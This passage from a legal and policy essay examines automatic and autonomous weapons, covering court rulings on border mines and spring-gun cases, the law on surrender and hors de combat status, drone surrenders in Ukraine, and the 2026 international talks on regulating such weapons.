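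After reunification, German courts convicted former defence minister Heinz Kessler, former deputy defence minister Fritz Streletz and Egon Krenz, the last communist head of state, over some of these deaths. Their prison sentences ranged from five and a half to seven and a half years. Mines caused five of the seven deaths in the case against Kessler. One victim was Wolfgang Vogler, aged 25, who lay wounded for twenty minutes in July 1974 before guards dragged him to a lorry. He reached a hospital two hours later and died there.

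None of the three had fired a shot or laid a mine. The German courts nevertheless convicted Streletz and Kessler of intentional homicide as indirect principals, meaning people who commit a crime through others. Approving a system in advance, far from any victim, was enough for liability because both men had sat on the National Defence Council, whose decisions were a necessary condition for the orders at the border, and both knew that people were dying as a result.

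In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the men's complaint that Germany was punishing them for acts that had been legal when they committed them. Under East Germany's own statutes, firearms were the most extreme measure, and guards had to preserve life where possible, spare juveniles if they could, and give first aid to the wounded, none of which a mine can do. The Court held that using mines and automatic-fire systems, "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect", flagrantly infringed rights in the East German constitution. It said the same of the orders to guards to "annihilate" people who crossed the border, and observed that the victims were unarmed and threatened no one.

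The passage is the clearest statement by an international court against automatic killing, but the judges were deciding whether the leaders could have foreseen that their conduct was criminal, so they did not need to consider whether an automatic weapon could ever be lawful at a border. They also condemned the automatic devices and the human guards together. The East Germans stopped using mines and automatic devices in about 1984, but leaving the decision to fire to human guards did not end the killings. Guards kept shooting people under unchanged orders until 1989, and one killed Chris Gueffroy at the Wall in February of that year.

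### Do fences and warning signs help?

A government that defends a zone with automatic force can argue that it has kept innocent people out by fencing the zone, posting signs and telling the neighbours, so anyone who still enters is either an enemy or has accepted the danger. Two cases about Turkish minefields show how far courts accept this argument.

In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey*, the army had mined land where villagers used to graze their animals. A mine wounded nine-year-old Erkan Erol and the other children who had gone in with him to gather their sheep, according to Harvard Law School's *Anti-Personnel Mines Case Decided by ECtHR* (2006). The European Court unanimously found that Turkey had violated the right to life, although the boy survived. Lexploria's *Paşa and Erkan Erol against Turkey* records that the army had surrounded the field with two rows of barbed wire, set relatively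 far apart. The judges called this clearly insufficient to stop children and found it incomprehensible that anyone had mined a pasture in this way.

Ten years later, in *Sarıhan v. Turkey*, the same court accepted the precautions as adequate. Erkan Sarıhan was 12 and herding sheep in a minefield 150 metres from his village when a mine exploded in the summer of 2003, badly injuring his face, hands and chest. This field had barbed wire and warning signs, the army had regularly cautioned the villagers through their mayor, and two soldiers manned a watch post, though they could not see the whole field. The judges found no violation by five votes to two. They reasoned that a boy of 12 could understand the danger of a forbidden military zone, and that no precautions can protect everyone completely because human conduct is unpredictable.

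Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court's case law, criticized the ruling, arguing that fences and prohibitions attract children as often as they repel them, and that the army had knowingly put mines beside pastures where children looked after sheep. Three years after the accident, the same minefield seriously injured a 13-year-old. This second injury is strong evidence against the majority's view that the precautions were adequate. The military inquiry had recommended moving the watch post so soldiers could see the entire field, and adding signs for people who could not read.

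*Sarıhan* shows that warnings can help a state, but the judges asked only whether Turkey had taken enough care to prevent an accident. They did not hold that it could deliberately kill a boy for entering the field. A gun programmed to fire at whoever crosses a line is meant to hit that person, so its user must justify shooting him, and evidence of having tried to keep him away is not enough. In the Cyprus cases, the judges had already held that crossing a line did not justify shooting someone, even after shouted warnings.

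These cases give little support to another assumption in the argument from exclusion zones, that most people who enter will be dangerous. Those who set off the devices or came under fire included a man looking for a peafowl, children with sheep, an officer with authority to search, and a retired fireman collecting snails. Signs and fences probably kept away many others, whom court reports do not count. But a person who ignores a sign may be careless, desperate, illiterate or very young, and a tripwire responds to all of them in the same way.

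The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 takes a similar approach to prison camps, where everyone knows where the boundary is. Article 42 treats the use of weapons against prisoners of war, especially those trying to escape, as an extreme measure and always requires warnings appropriate to the circumstances first. The Red Cross commentary on the convention accordingly opposes automatic fire on escaping prisoners. A notice on the fence would be a poor substitute for a guard's shout, since a prisoner who is already climbing has presumably decided to ignore the notice, and a shout gives him another chance to come down. The convention also treats an unsuccessful escape as a disciplinary matter, which would make little sense if escaping were itself a reason to kill.

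### Sentry guns in Korea and around Gaza

Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, revisited *Katko* to consider what it means for security robots. The closest military equivalents of the spring gun are the sentry guns that South Korea and Israel have developed for their borders. Published accounts of both countries' guns mostly describe a person approving the shot.

In 2006, a Samsung company unveiled the SGR-A1, a machine gun with heat and video cameras, for South Korea's border with North Korea. It could detect a person and demand a password. Its developers said a human should make the final decision to shoot, but press reports also described an automatic mode. It is unclear whether soldiers ever used that mode at the border. Another South Korean manufacturer, DoDAAM, said its Super aEgis II gun could originally fire by itself. After customers asked for safeguards, the company made the gun require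 an operator's password before firing.

The Israeli system, Sentry Tech, consists of machine guns in armoured housings along the Gaza fence. Sensors alert soldiers in a control room, who look at the video, obtain a commander's permission and fire by remote control. Early reports said the army hoped eventually to automate the whole sequence. Public accounts of its actual use describe remote control, and in that mode it is not an autonomous weapon.

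If a soldier actually examines each person and approves each shot, these guns avoid the main objection in *Ceballos*, because a person can decide not to fire. The soldier may still shoot unlawfully, as the guards in Germany and Cyprus did. A commander who switches on an automatic mode and leaves is in much the same position as Ceballos, except that his machine may detect far more than a door moving.

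That difference matters because every device in the decided cases reacted to a footstep or a tug on a wire. A camera with good software might tell a child from an adult or a crowbar from a rifle, and it could give a spoken warning and wait. These abilities would weaken the complaint that automatic force is indiscriminate. They might also weaken the complaint about luck, since a user who understood the system would know better what it would do than a man who had wired up a pistol. But they would not give the user a right to kill that he would lack if he were present. If a machine had correctly identified Stephen as an unarmed teenager stealing musical equipment, that would have shown that nobody was allowed to shoot him.

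The harder case is an intruder whom a guard would be entitled to shoot. When the California court wrote that a person on the spot might hold back, it was mainly thinking of someone who realises that deadly force is unnecessary. A device with better recognition might partly replace that judgement. But the court also mentioned mercy, and a guard with a legal right to fire may still decide not to. The court did not have to say whether the law protects an intruder's chance of being spared in this way, because Ceballos had no right to shoot.

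## May an autonomous weapon attack an enemy soldier who is no danger at that moment?

The laws of war usually allow soldiers to attack an enemy who poses no immediate danger, whether they use a rifle or an autonomous weapon. A sentry who sees an enemy patrol normally has a right to shoot, unlike Ceballos, who had no right to shoot the boy at his garage door. The exceptions are difficult for an autonomous weapon because a soldier who surrenders or collapses gains protection at once, and the person who switched on the weapon may be miles away when that happens.

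### Why armies may kill sleeping soldiers

Under status-based targeting, an attacker does not have to give a warning, attempt an arrest or use the least force that would work. *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (Corn, Blank and colleagues, 2013) describes lethal force against identified enemy fighters as a first resort.

The rule exists mainly because a soldier is dangerous as part of an organisation. A gunner who is asleep tonight will be back at his gun in the morning, and a battalion that retreats today may counterattack next week. If an army had to wait until each enemy soldier aimed at somebody, the enemy would choose when every fight began. The rule is also fairly easy to apply when fighters wear uniforms, and a clear line between soldiers and everyone else helps to protect civilians. In return for being open to attack, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers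 without facing trial for murder.

The law is not entirely consistent about which defenseless soldiers may be attacked. Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, point out that it protects a soldier knocked unconscious in battle but not one asleep in his barracks, although neither can defend himself. Part of the reason is that a sleeping soldier will be fit to fight within hours, but a soldier stunned by a blast may also recover within the hour.

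### Who is exempt

Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their exemption from attack while they do so, even if they are not shooting at anyone. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that acting as a lookout, phoning in mortar strikes, carrying supplies to fighting units and planting bombs can all count. A camera might show only a man on a roof with a telephone, in which case the presumption of civilian status would protect him.

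Wood concludes that when fighters wear no uniform, soldiers must often hold their fire until someone acts violently. He thinks a machine could follow the same policy, treating people as civilians until it detected, for instance, someone pointing a weapon at friendly troops. Such a machine would attack few people who were harmless at the time. The problem of attacking harmless enemies is therefore greatest in wars between regular armies, where a uniform is enough to make someone a target.

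Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on fighters who are *hors de combat*. A fighter qualifies if he is "in the power of an adverse Party", clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because he is wounded or sick. He loses this protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape. The article applies if the attacker recognises the person's condition or should have recognised it. An attacker who fails to notice a surrender can therefore break the rule, although, as Umbrello and Wood note, he commits a war crime only if he knew of it.

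A wound alone does not protect a soldier from attack. Wood stresses that a badly injured soldier who keeps shooting remains a target. What an attacker "should" recognise also depends on what he can find out. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming, while a pilot strafing the same trench in a fast aircraft has almost no way of knowing that the man is hurt. Lawyers call this principle the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom an American court at Nuremberg judged by the information reasonably available to him.

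Wood applies the same reasoning to machines, so the care the law requires would vary with a weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting. This argument has a gap, because a pilot cannot help being high up, whereas an army chooses which camera to fit and whether to send a machine that cannot tell a wounded man from a healthy one. Wood answers that proportionality would limit the use of such machines case by case. But the proportionality rule he quotes weighs only harm to civilians, so it is unclear how harm to a wounded soldier would count.

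Another rule forbids denying quarter, which means ordering or threatening that there will be no survivors, or fighting on that basis. The ICRC argues that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could violate this rule if they cannot recognise surrender or incapacity, especially if an army uses them in swarms, because the army could then expect repeated strikes on people already out of the fight. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) points out that it is unclear whether the rule requires armies to preserve the enemy's chance to surrender or only forbids them to take it away deliberately. Armies do not usually have to offer that chance before they attack, and an artillery barrage rarely gives one.

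### Capture or kill

Suppose special forces enter a house and find an enemy commander in the shower, with his back to them. They could easily seize him, but one of them shoots him in the head. Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, uses this case to ask whether an attacker may kill a soldier he could safely capture.

Lawyers have argued about this especially since 2009, when the ICRC published guidance on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC wrote that force against lawful targets must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. It cited a former vice-president, Jean Pictet, who had written that soldiers should not wound an enemy they can capture, or kill one they can put out of action by wounding him.

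The guidance was less demanding than its critics sometimes suggested. It did not require attackers to accept any extra risk to themselves, and the restraint would matter mostly where an army already controlled the area. Its principal author said breaking the rule would not be a crime. Even so, several of the ICRC's outside experts said the passage had surprised them late in the consultations. Hays Parks, an American colonel and military lawyer, called the theory "flawed beyond repair".

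Goodman defends a similar duty but bases it instead on Article 41 and the same protocol's Article 35, which prohibits weapons and methods that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. In his view, these articles forbid killing an enemy when it is manifestly unnecessary. In another of his examples, a fighter is hiding at the bottom of a dry well with a handgun but no food or rope. The platoon that finds him has plenty of time, but its commander orders three grenades dropped on the fighter.

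Goodman concedes that no treaty states such a duty outright, and that armies which spare enemies in these situations may do so as policy, without believing that the law requires it. But he points out that his opponents have not shown that states claim a right to kill where capture is plainly safe. Even in the ICRC's consultations, no expert argued that commanders should in practice kill unarmed enemies whom they could clearly capture without undue risk.

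Goodman's critics have the better case under current law. Corn and colleagues replied on Lawfare, a website about national-security law, that most of his support came from commentators rather than states, and that the text of Article 41 contains no such rule. In a later Lawfare post, Goodman himself described the view that there is no duty to choose the lesser harm as mainstream.

Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, also denies that soldiers have a duty to wound or capture. But he would treat an enemy who has been "effectively captured" as already *hors de combat*, which often leads to the result Goodman wants. The man in the well has no way out, so he has probably been effectively captured. The two approaches are more likely to give different results when the decision is made away from the scene. In another of Goodman's examples, officials planning a raid weeks in advance conclude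 that capturing a man would be easier than killing him, but decide to kill him because holding him would harm diplomatic relations. Nobody has effectively captured him, so Schmitt's approach doesn't protect him.

Israel's Supreme Court asked more of soldiers than the ICRC did. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, it held that the army must always consider arrest, but need not attempt it when the risk to soldiers' lives is too great. This implies that soldiers should sometimes accept a smaller risk. The judges thought arrest might be particularly practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the area. Goodman cites the judgment in support of restraint towards enemy combatants, but it is weaker authority on soldiers in uniform because the court was dealing with people it classed as civilians taking a direct part in hostilities.

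### The naked soldier

Some soldiers have declined to shoot enemies whom the law plainly allowed them to kill. The American philosopher Michael Walzer collected several of their accounts in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In the First World War, the poet Robert Graves looked through his telescopic sight and saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who fired. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell wrote that such a man was visibly a fellow creature.

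Walzer did not think the law should forbid these shots. He argued that a soldier loses his immunity by becoming a fighter and does not regain it while bathing. But the stories suggest that it is hard to kill an enemy after seeing him as an ordinary person. More recently, Daniel Restrepo has questioned whether there are good reasons to kill the naked soldier at all, and has defended mercy. Maciek Zając has replied that armies are right to try to strike enemies who cannot strike back, as they do with aircraft and artillery. Umbrello and Wood, who discuss this debate, think that arguments as strict as Restrepo's may rule out too much.

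The marksman has a right to fire here, so the question of mercy that *Ceballos* left open arises. An autonomous weapon would take away the bather's chance of being spared by a man like Graves, though Graves's sergeant shows how slim that chance could be. A machine might also spare people, but for different reasons. Sparrow suggests that a weapon could identify enemy troops by looking for human-sized heat sources within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Such a weapon would ignore the bather if he had left his rifle in the trench, but it would attack a man asleep beside his rifle.

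### When the attacker risks no one's life

The ICRC's guidance and Goodman's basic case both assume that capture puts nobody on the attacking side in danger. That is rarely true for infantry, because an enemy who seems helpless may have a grenade. If an army sends a machine instead, the immediate danger is to equipment, so anyone who accepts a duty to capture should expect it to apply more often. Goodman distinguishes a definite military advantage from mere inconvenience, and the possible loss of a cheap drone looks closer to inconvenience.

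Sending a machine instead of soldiers may remove the danger of making a capture, but most drones cannot take a prisoner. If a drone flies on, the enemy soldier can pick up his rifle and rejoin his unit.

Umbrello and Wood propose a stronger restraint. They imagine a tank unit in the desert that meets Iraqi foot soldiers who carry only small arms and have no visible radio. The Iraqis are armed and have not surrendered, but Umbrello and Wood consider them arguably *hors de combat* because they cannot harm the tanks or summon anyone who can. If the tanks are escorting infantry, the same Iraqis are lawful targets because they could kill the infantrymen. Umbrello and Wood also argue that an autonomous drone passing over an isolated enemy company on its way to a target should leave the company alone if the drone is flying by itself, but may attack if it is protecting soldiers on the ground.

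This would be a large change, because much of modern warfare consists of striking people who cannot hit back at the weapon that kills them. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, note that the law of armed conflict has never been meant to ensure a fair fight. Umbrello and Wood also admit that they have no direct answer to the example of a military train far from the front. An enemy may lawfully bomb the train even though the soldiers aboard are not yet in combat and may be defenceless.

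Wood has since moved away from this reading. In his 2025 article he calls the broad view of defencelessness "arguably incorrect", because an enemy who is neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to fight, however hopeless his position. The later view fits the law better, because the company in the hills may attack the drone's owners tomorrow even though it cannot hurt the drone.

The absence of risk to the attacker matters more when the enemy's intentions are unclear. A soldier who sees an enemy's hands move may have half a second to decide whether the man is surrendering or reaching for a weapon, and could be killed if he waits. The user of a machine does not have that excuse if the machine is the only thing within the enemy's range. The law protects anyone whom an attacker should have recognised as surrendering, and it seems reasonable to expect more patience from an attacker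 who risks only a drone by waiting.

### Can a machine recognise surrender?

The ICRC argues that a target's legal status must remain stable between activation and attack, because users have to judge possible strikes in advance. A tank will very probably still be a military objective in an hour, but a soldier's status can change much faster, with little difference in the heat or shape that matched the target profile.

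States also do not all agree on how soldiers signal surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. In sensor data, a man laying down his rifle and raising his hands may resemble one about to aim it. Wounded soldiers may wave incoherently from pain, or move towards enemy lines for medical help, which could resemble an advance. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violations, and wants a treaty to ban such targeting.

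Sparrow distinguishes between seeing what people do and understanding what they mean. His 2015 article is out of date on the first problem. He wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving platform in natural light, but drones in Ukraine now routinely hold a lock on their targets while flying. Smoke and darkness still make recognition harder, as they do for people.

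Sparrow's second problem has held up better than his first. A soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting and to make that unmistakable to the enemy, but the gestures for doing so vary between countries and types of unit. He may also be pretending. If a machine spared everyone who raised their hands, soldiers could raise them whenever it appeared and start shooting again after it left. Feigning surrender is illegal, but perhaps nobody would find out. Even honest surrenders are a problem if the machine cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thinks that soldiers whom nobody collected within a reasonable time could rightfully start fighting again, which would make the enemy suspicious of every later surrender to a machine.

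Wood replies that the law does not require attackers to infer intentions a soldier has not expressed. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the soldier has to make himself understood. Wood reports that some existing systems already recognise familiar signs of surrender, such as dropped weapons and raised hands. This answer works well for a soldier standing in the open with both arms up, but less well for one who has a broken arm or is signalling through smoke. "Clearly" must also mean clearly to a reasonable human observer, because if it depended on the attacker's sensors, an army could reduce its enemies' protection by using worse ones.

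Sparrow considers giving troops radio beacons to signal surrender to machines. Ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles might carry them, but he doubts that every infantryman would, let alone every militia member. If machines recognised only the beacon, a soldier who had lost his could not surrender to them.

### Using the weapons only where there are no civilians

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the law applies to each use of a weapon, so commanders can comply by restricting the place, the time and the task. Brehm likewise thinks these weapons can be used lawfully where the laws of war allow people or objects to be targeted by category, provided that humans limit each attack in space and time and keep control of it. Such restrictions can greatly reduce the danger to civilians, for example by confining attacks to waters where submarines hunt each other or to trenches that an army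 is confident civilians have left.

They give much less protection to soldiers who have stopped fighting. Soldiers often surrender or lie wounded in trench lines where there are no civilians, so a commander can be right that everyone in the area belongs to the enemy's forces and still send a weapon that kills people it is forbidden to attack.

Sparrow therefore prefers to restrict autonomous weapons to kinds of combat in which surrender is easy to recognise. Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck. Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry in towns and jungles.

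He also discusses a weapon that attacks only forces that are firing at the time. It would largely avoid attacking people who have surrendered, and would also spare most soldiers who are harmless at that moment. But it would be considerably less useful militarily, since enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when it came near. It could still suppress their fire by circling overhead, but it could not attack a column moving up to the front.

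The length of the mission also matters. Sparrow compares a weapon on a "tight leash" with an ordinary torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes. If the crew of the target ship surrenders after the launch, their deaths are a tragedy, but whoever fired did nothing wrong, because he checked the ship first. A weapon on a "long leash" may wander for a long time and find targets that nobody has checked, so it is more likely to encounter someone who has surrendered. Sparrow also suggests that an attacker may owe each person he might kill some effort to check whether that person has surrendered, and a low average error rate would not satisfy this duty. On either view, the time since a human last looked at the target is a better measure of the danger to surrendering soldiers than the number of civilians nearby.

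### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine have already surrendered to drones. In late 2022 the Ukrainian military published a video explaining to Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone and follow it to Ukrainian troops.

The Wall Street Journal reported one such surrender in 2023. That May, Ukrainian drones were attacking a trench near Bakhmut when a Russian soldier in it, Ruslan Anitin, began pleading with one of them through gestures. The crew saw him on their screen and, with their commander's agreement, decided to try to take him alive. They dropped a note telling him to surrender and follow the drone. He walked behind it to the Ukrainian lines while his own side fired at him.

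In July 2025 Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade announced that it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region without using infantry in the assault. According to the brigade, drones and explosive-laden ground robots attacked a Russian position, and when another robot approached, the surviving soldiers held up a cardboard sign to signal that they wanted to surrender. A drone then guided them to Ukrainian troops. This account comes from the brigade itself, which had an interest in publicising the operation.

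These cases weaken the claim that nobody can surrender to a machine. They also suggest that an unmanned attacker can sometimes accept a surrender, since a drone can lead people to soldiers who will take them prisoner. That makes Goodman's duty more practical than it would be if a drone could only kill a man or fly away. But this kind of capture works only if friendly troops are within walking distance and the prisoner survives the walk.

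The cases give little evidence about whether autonomous weapons can recognise surrender, because people were operating the machines. Anitin used improvised gestures, and the men near Kharkiv wrote a message on cardboard. The operators understood both without preparation. A future system might also interpret such signals correctly, but it would need to do more than match a human shape to a target profile, and it would need instructions for what to do next.

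These cases also don't show how often attempts to surrender succeed, because armies have good reason to publish films of enemies giving up and little reason to publish ones of drones killing men with their hands raised. In both cases the machines had been attacking the same soldiers shortly before, and the attack stopped because someone was watching the video. If the ten drones at Chasiv Yar did cut their communications before searching for Russian soldiers, nobody could have seen a cardboard sign or called off the strike.

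## What limits on autonomous weapons have states accepted?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general laws of war still determine whether such a weapon may attack a sleeping soldier and when it must spare a wounded one. In September 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding, and it does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. The closest binding agreement is the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which five European states have left since 2025.

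### The text of September 2026

A group of government experts worked on the text for three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. The UN's disarmament office lists four drafts from the last nine months, followed by a final report (UNODA, 2026). The official date of adoption is 4 September. *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that the chair stopped the clock that evening and delegates finished in the early hours of the next day.

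The report describes the weapons it covers. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the group understood this description to depend on what a weapon can do. The group had considered wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function but did not adopt it, so a manufacturer could not exclude a sentry gun from the description by selling it mainly as a surveillance camera.

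The chair also explained that the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the people planning the attack have selected themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If they have named only a category and the machine selects which members to strike, the weapon stays in the class. A commander who sends drones against any infantry they find in a valley is therefore using a weapon in that class. A commander who sends them against a company he has already located may not be, even if he hasn't looked at the individual soldiers, some of whom may be wounded or trying to surrender.

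Much of the rest of the report restates existing law. According to In den Bosch's summary a week later, at a meeting to prepare the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, it affirms that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that complying with them requires control and human judgement. It also includes measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. The ICRC welcomed the affirmation that accountability cannot pass to a machine, but told the same meeting that the report recalled general rules where developers and users needed specific guidance. Before the report was adopted, Turkey had put on record that "must" in the text reflected only obligations that each state already had.

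More specific language disappeared in the last two days. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Human Rights Watch reported that the final text also lost its references to ethics and to making weapons predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, relaying a Washington Post article, attributes such cuts to American and Russian diplomats who worked for about 15 hours in closed session, with some ten lawyers on each side. By its account, they also deleted a requirement for a person to check certain AI-identified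 targets before a strike.

Some of the losses directly affect people who pose no danger. The July draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Brazil and the ICRC said the final report omitted this prohibition. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. That rule would have barred a drone sent to find tanks from looking for soldiers on its own. It seems to have been dropped very late, because on the last day Turkey was still explaining how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters.

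According to Human Rights Watch, the final version also narrows the text from all international law to international humanitarian law only. Another United Nations transcript shows that one delegate had defended the broader wording during the talks, arguing that human-rights law also applies in armed conflict. The chair's summary is slightly broader than Human Rights Watch's, since it refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict". Neither version covers a migrant at a border fence in peacetime, whose protection comes from law-enforcement rules.

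### Limits on what the weapons may attack

Drafts from May and December 2025 would have restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC objected that the July 2026 draft had removed this restriction and asked the group to restore it, since such objects are unlikely to have become civilian by the time a weapon strikes.

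The restriction would have prohibited an attack like the one in Zaporizhzhia, if that drone did pick out the propane tanks at a petrol station by itself. It would not protect a tank crew asleep in their vehicle, because a weapon could still attack the tank.

The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would prohibit developing or using, "in all circumstances", any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way.

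Under that wording, an army could not leave a sentry gun in automatic mode to fire at human shapes, even on a front line where every human shape is an enemy soldier. It also could not send out drones like those that reportedly hunted Russian soldiers at Chasiv Yar. The ban would apply even if an operator supervised the weapon. It would therefore protect sleeping and retreating soldiers from these weapons, although a rifleman may lawfully shoot them. The ICRC presents the ban as an addition to existing law.

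The ban would still allow a soldier to fire the same gun by remote control after looking at the person in front of it. It would also allow an autonomous weapon to attack a warship and kill everyone aboard. It would cover only weapons that can kill, because the text it was meant for describes only those. The wording is least clear about things that people carry. A weapon that homes in on a hand-held radio technically reacts to an object, but it kills the person holding the radio. The clause on target profiles could cover that weapon, but a government that wanted to use it would surely dispute this.

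Besides the difficulty of telling protected people from lawful targets, the ICRC was worried that police forces might use such weapons and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. A ban on development deals with these risks better than a rule about battlefield use, which leaves the weapons in existence. The ban would mainly disadvantage an army that is short of soldiers and expects an infantry assault at night. That army would have to keep someone at a screen to approve each shot, and an enemy could stop its guns from firing by jamming the link.

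The final report contains neither provision. A week after its adoption, the ICRC described the ban on targeting people as an outstanding issue for future negotiations.

### Do autonomous weapons need a treaty of their own?

Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 such countries, including 70 of the convention's parties, more than half of its membership.

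At the September preparatory meeting, Austria argued that without common rules each country would develop its own approach and interpretation, which could undermine existing law. New Zealand wanted lasting shared obligations. Several governments also thought that ten years of discussion was enough. Panama doubted the value of continuing without a mandate to negotiate, and proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days at most if states only renewed the old arrangement.

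Russia replied that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for adding restrictions as a precaution. It claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and it wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control them.

At that meeting, the United States praised the September text and did not criticize the idea of a treaty. It asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It suggested a mandate of several years, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges in which governments would describe their own practice. Reuters reports that the United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to binding international rules.

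Israel stressed that the report did not prejudge what form any agreement should take. Turkey said on 4 September that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one. In its view, references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon at every phase. Turkey also wanted to protect legitimate research and industry, and said that nobody should read the text as requiring states to share source code or training data.

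Existing law already forbids attacking a soldier who has clearly surrendered, whatever the weapon, so the claim that it is enough has some force. But it leaves open how well a machine must recognise surrender before an army may deploy it, and a treaty could answer that. The late deletions also seem inconsistent with the claim. The ICRC regards requirements of predictability and reliability as a way to implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons, so a government that thinks the law already demands these qualities might have been expected to keep the words in a non-binding text. The chair reported on 3 September that some delegations did not regard the words as agreed legal terms or think that everyone understood them the same way. That is a reason to define the terms, as the chair had tried to do in his last draft.

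Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, made a better case for delay. It told the meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the countries that build and use these weapons did not join.

### The review conference of November 2026

The parties met again in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). In a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but the convention works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

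The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "develop" an instrument. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", as the conference's Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form. It could be a binding protocol, but need not be, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter* reports that the United States had wanted five years.

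Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Guardian, blames Russia above all. Diplomats said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks from the first day, whereas the American delegates had looked for a compromise. France and Germany were more open to a binding agreement than the report suggests by listing them among the countries that preferred a non-binding one. France had said in September that the next mandate could be to negotiate, and the German foreign ministry told reporters that it was ready to help negotiate a binding protocol, though it did not rule out supporting something weaker.

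Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. The decision creates no binding rules, so it changed nothing for soldiers on the battlefield.

### The ban on anti-personnel mines

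States have already banned one kind of autonomous weapon that targets people. The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ICRC's proposal on autonomous weapons uses almost the same words. Parties to the convention may never use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer these mines. The ban applies whether the victim is a soldier or a child, and even if the army has fenced and marked the minefield.

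The convention does not forbid an explosive charge that a soldier sets off after seeing who is there, because the victim does not trigger it. It also does not ban mines designed to be set off by vehicles, even though vehicles carry people. The ICRC's proposal makes much the same distinctions.

The convention does not cover most modern autonomous weapons because they are not mines. It defines a mine as a munition designed to be placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. A sentry gun shoots bullets and a hunting drone flies, so neither fits the definition. A drone that landed beside a path and exploded when somebody walked past would be hard to distinguish from a mine.

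More than 160 states had joined the convention banning anti-personnel mines by 2025, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or South Korea. Five members that border Russia have since left. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Their governments argued that Russia had never accepted the ban and might attack them, and that mines would help a small army slow an invasion. Ukraine, also a party, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the convention. Its legal position is weaker than theirs, because the convention has no provision for suspension and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

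The five countries that left are still bound by the 1996 amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as are Russia and the United States. It permits anti-personnel mines under certain conditions. Mines that do not destroy and deactivate themselves must normally lie in a marked area that soldiers monitor, with a fence or similar barrier to keep civilians out. The European Court of Human Rights examined this approach in the Turkish minefield cases.

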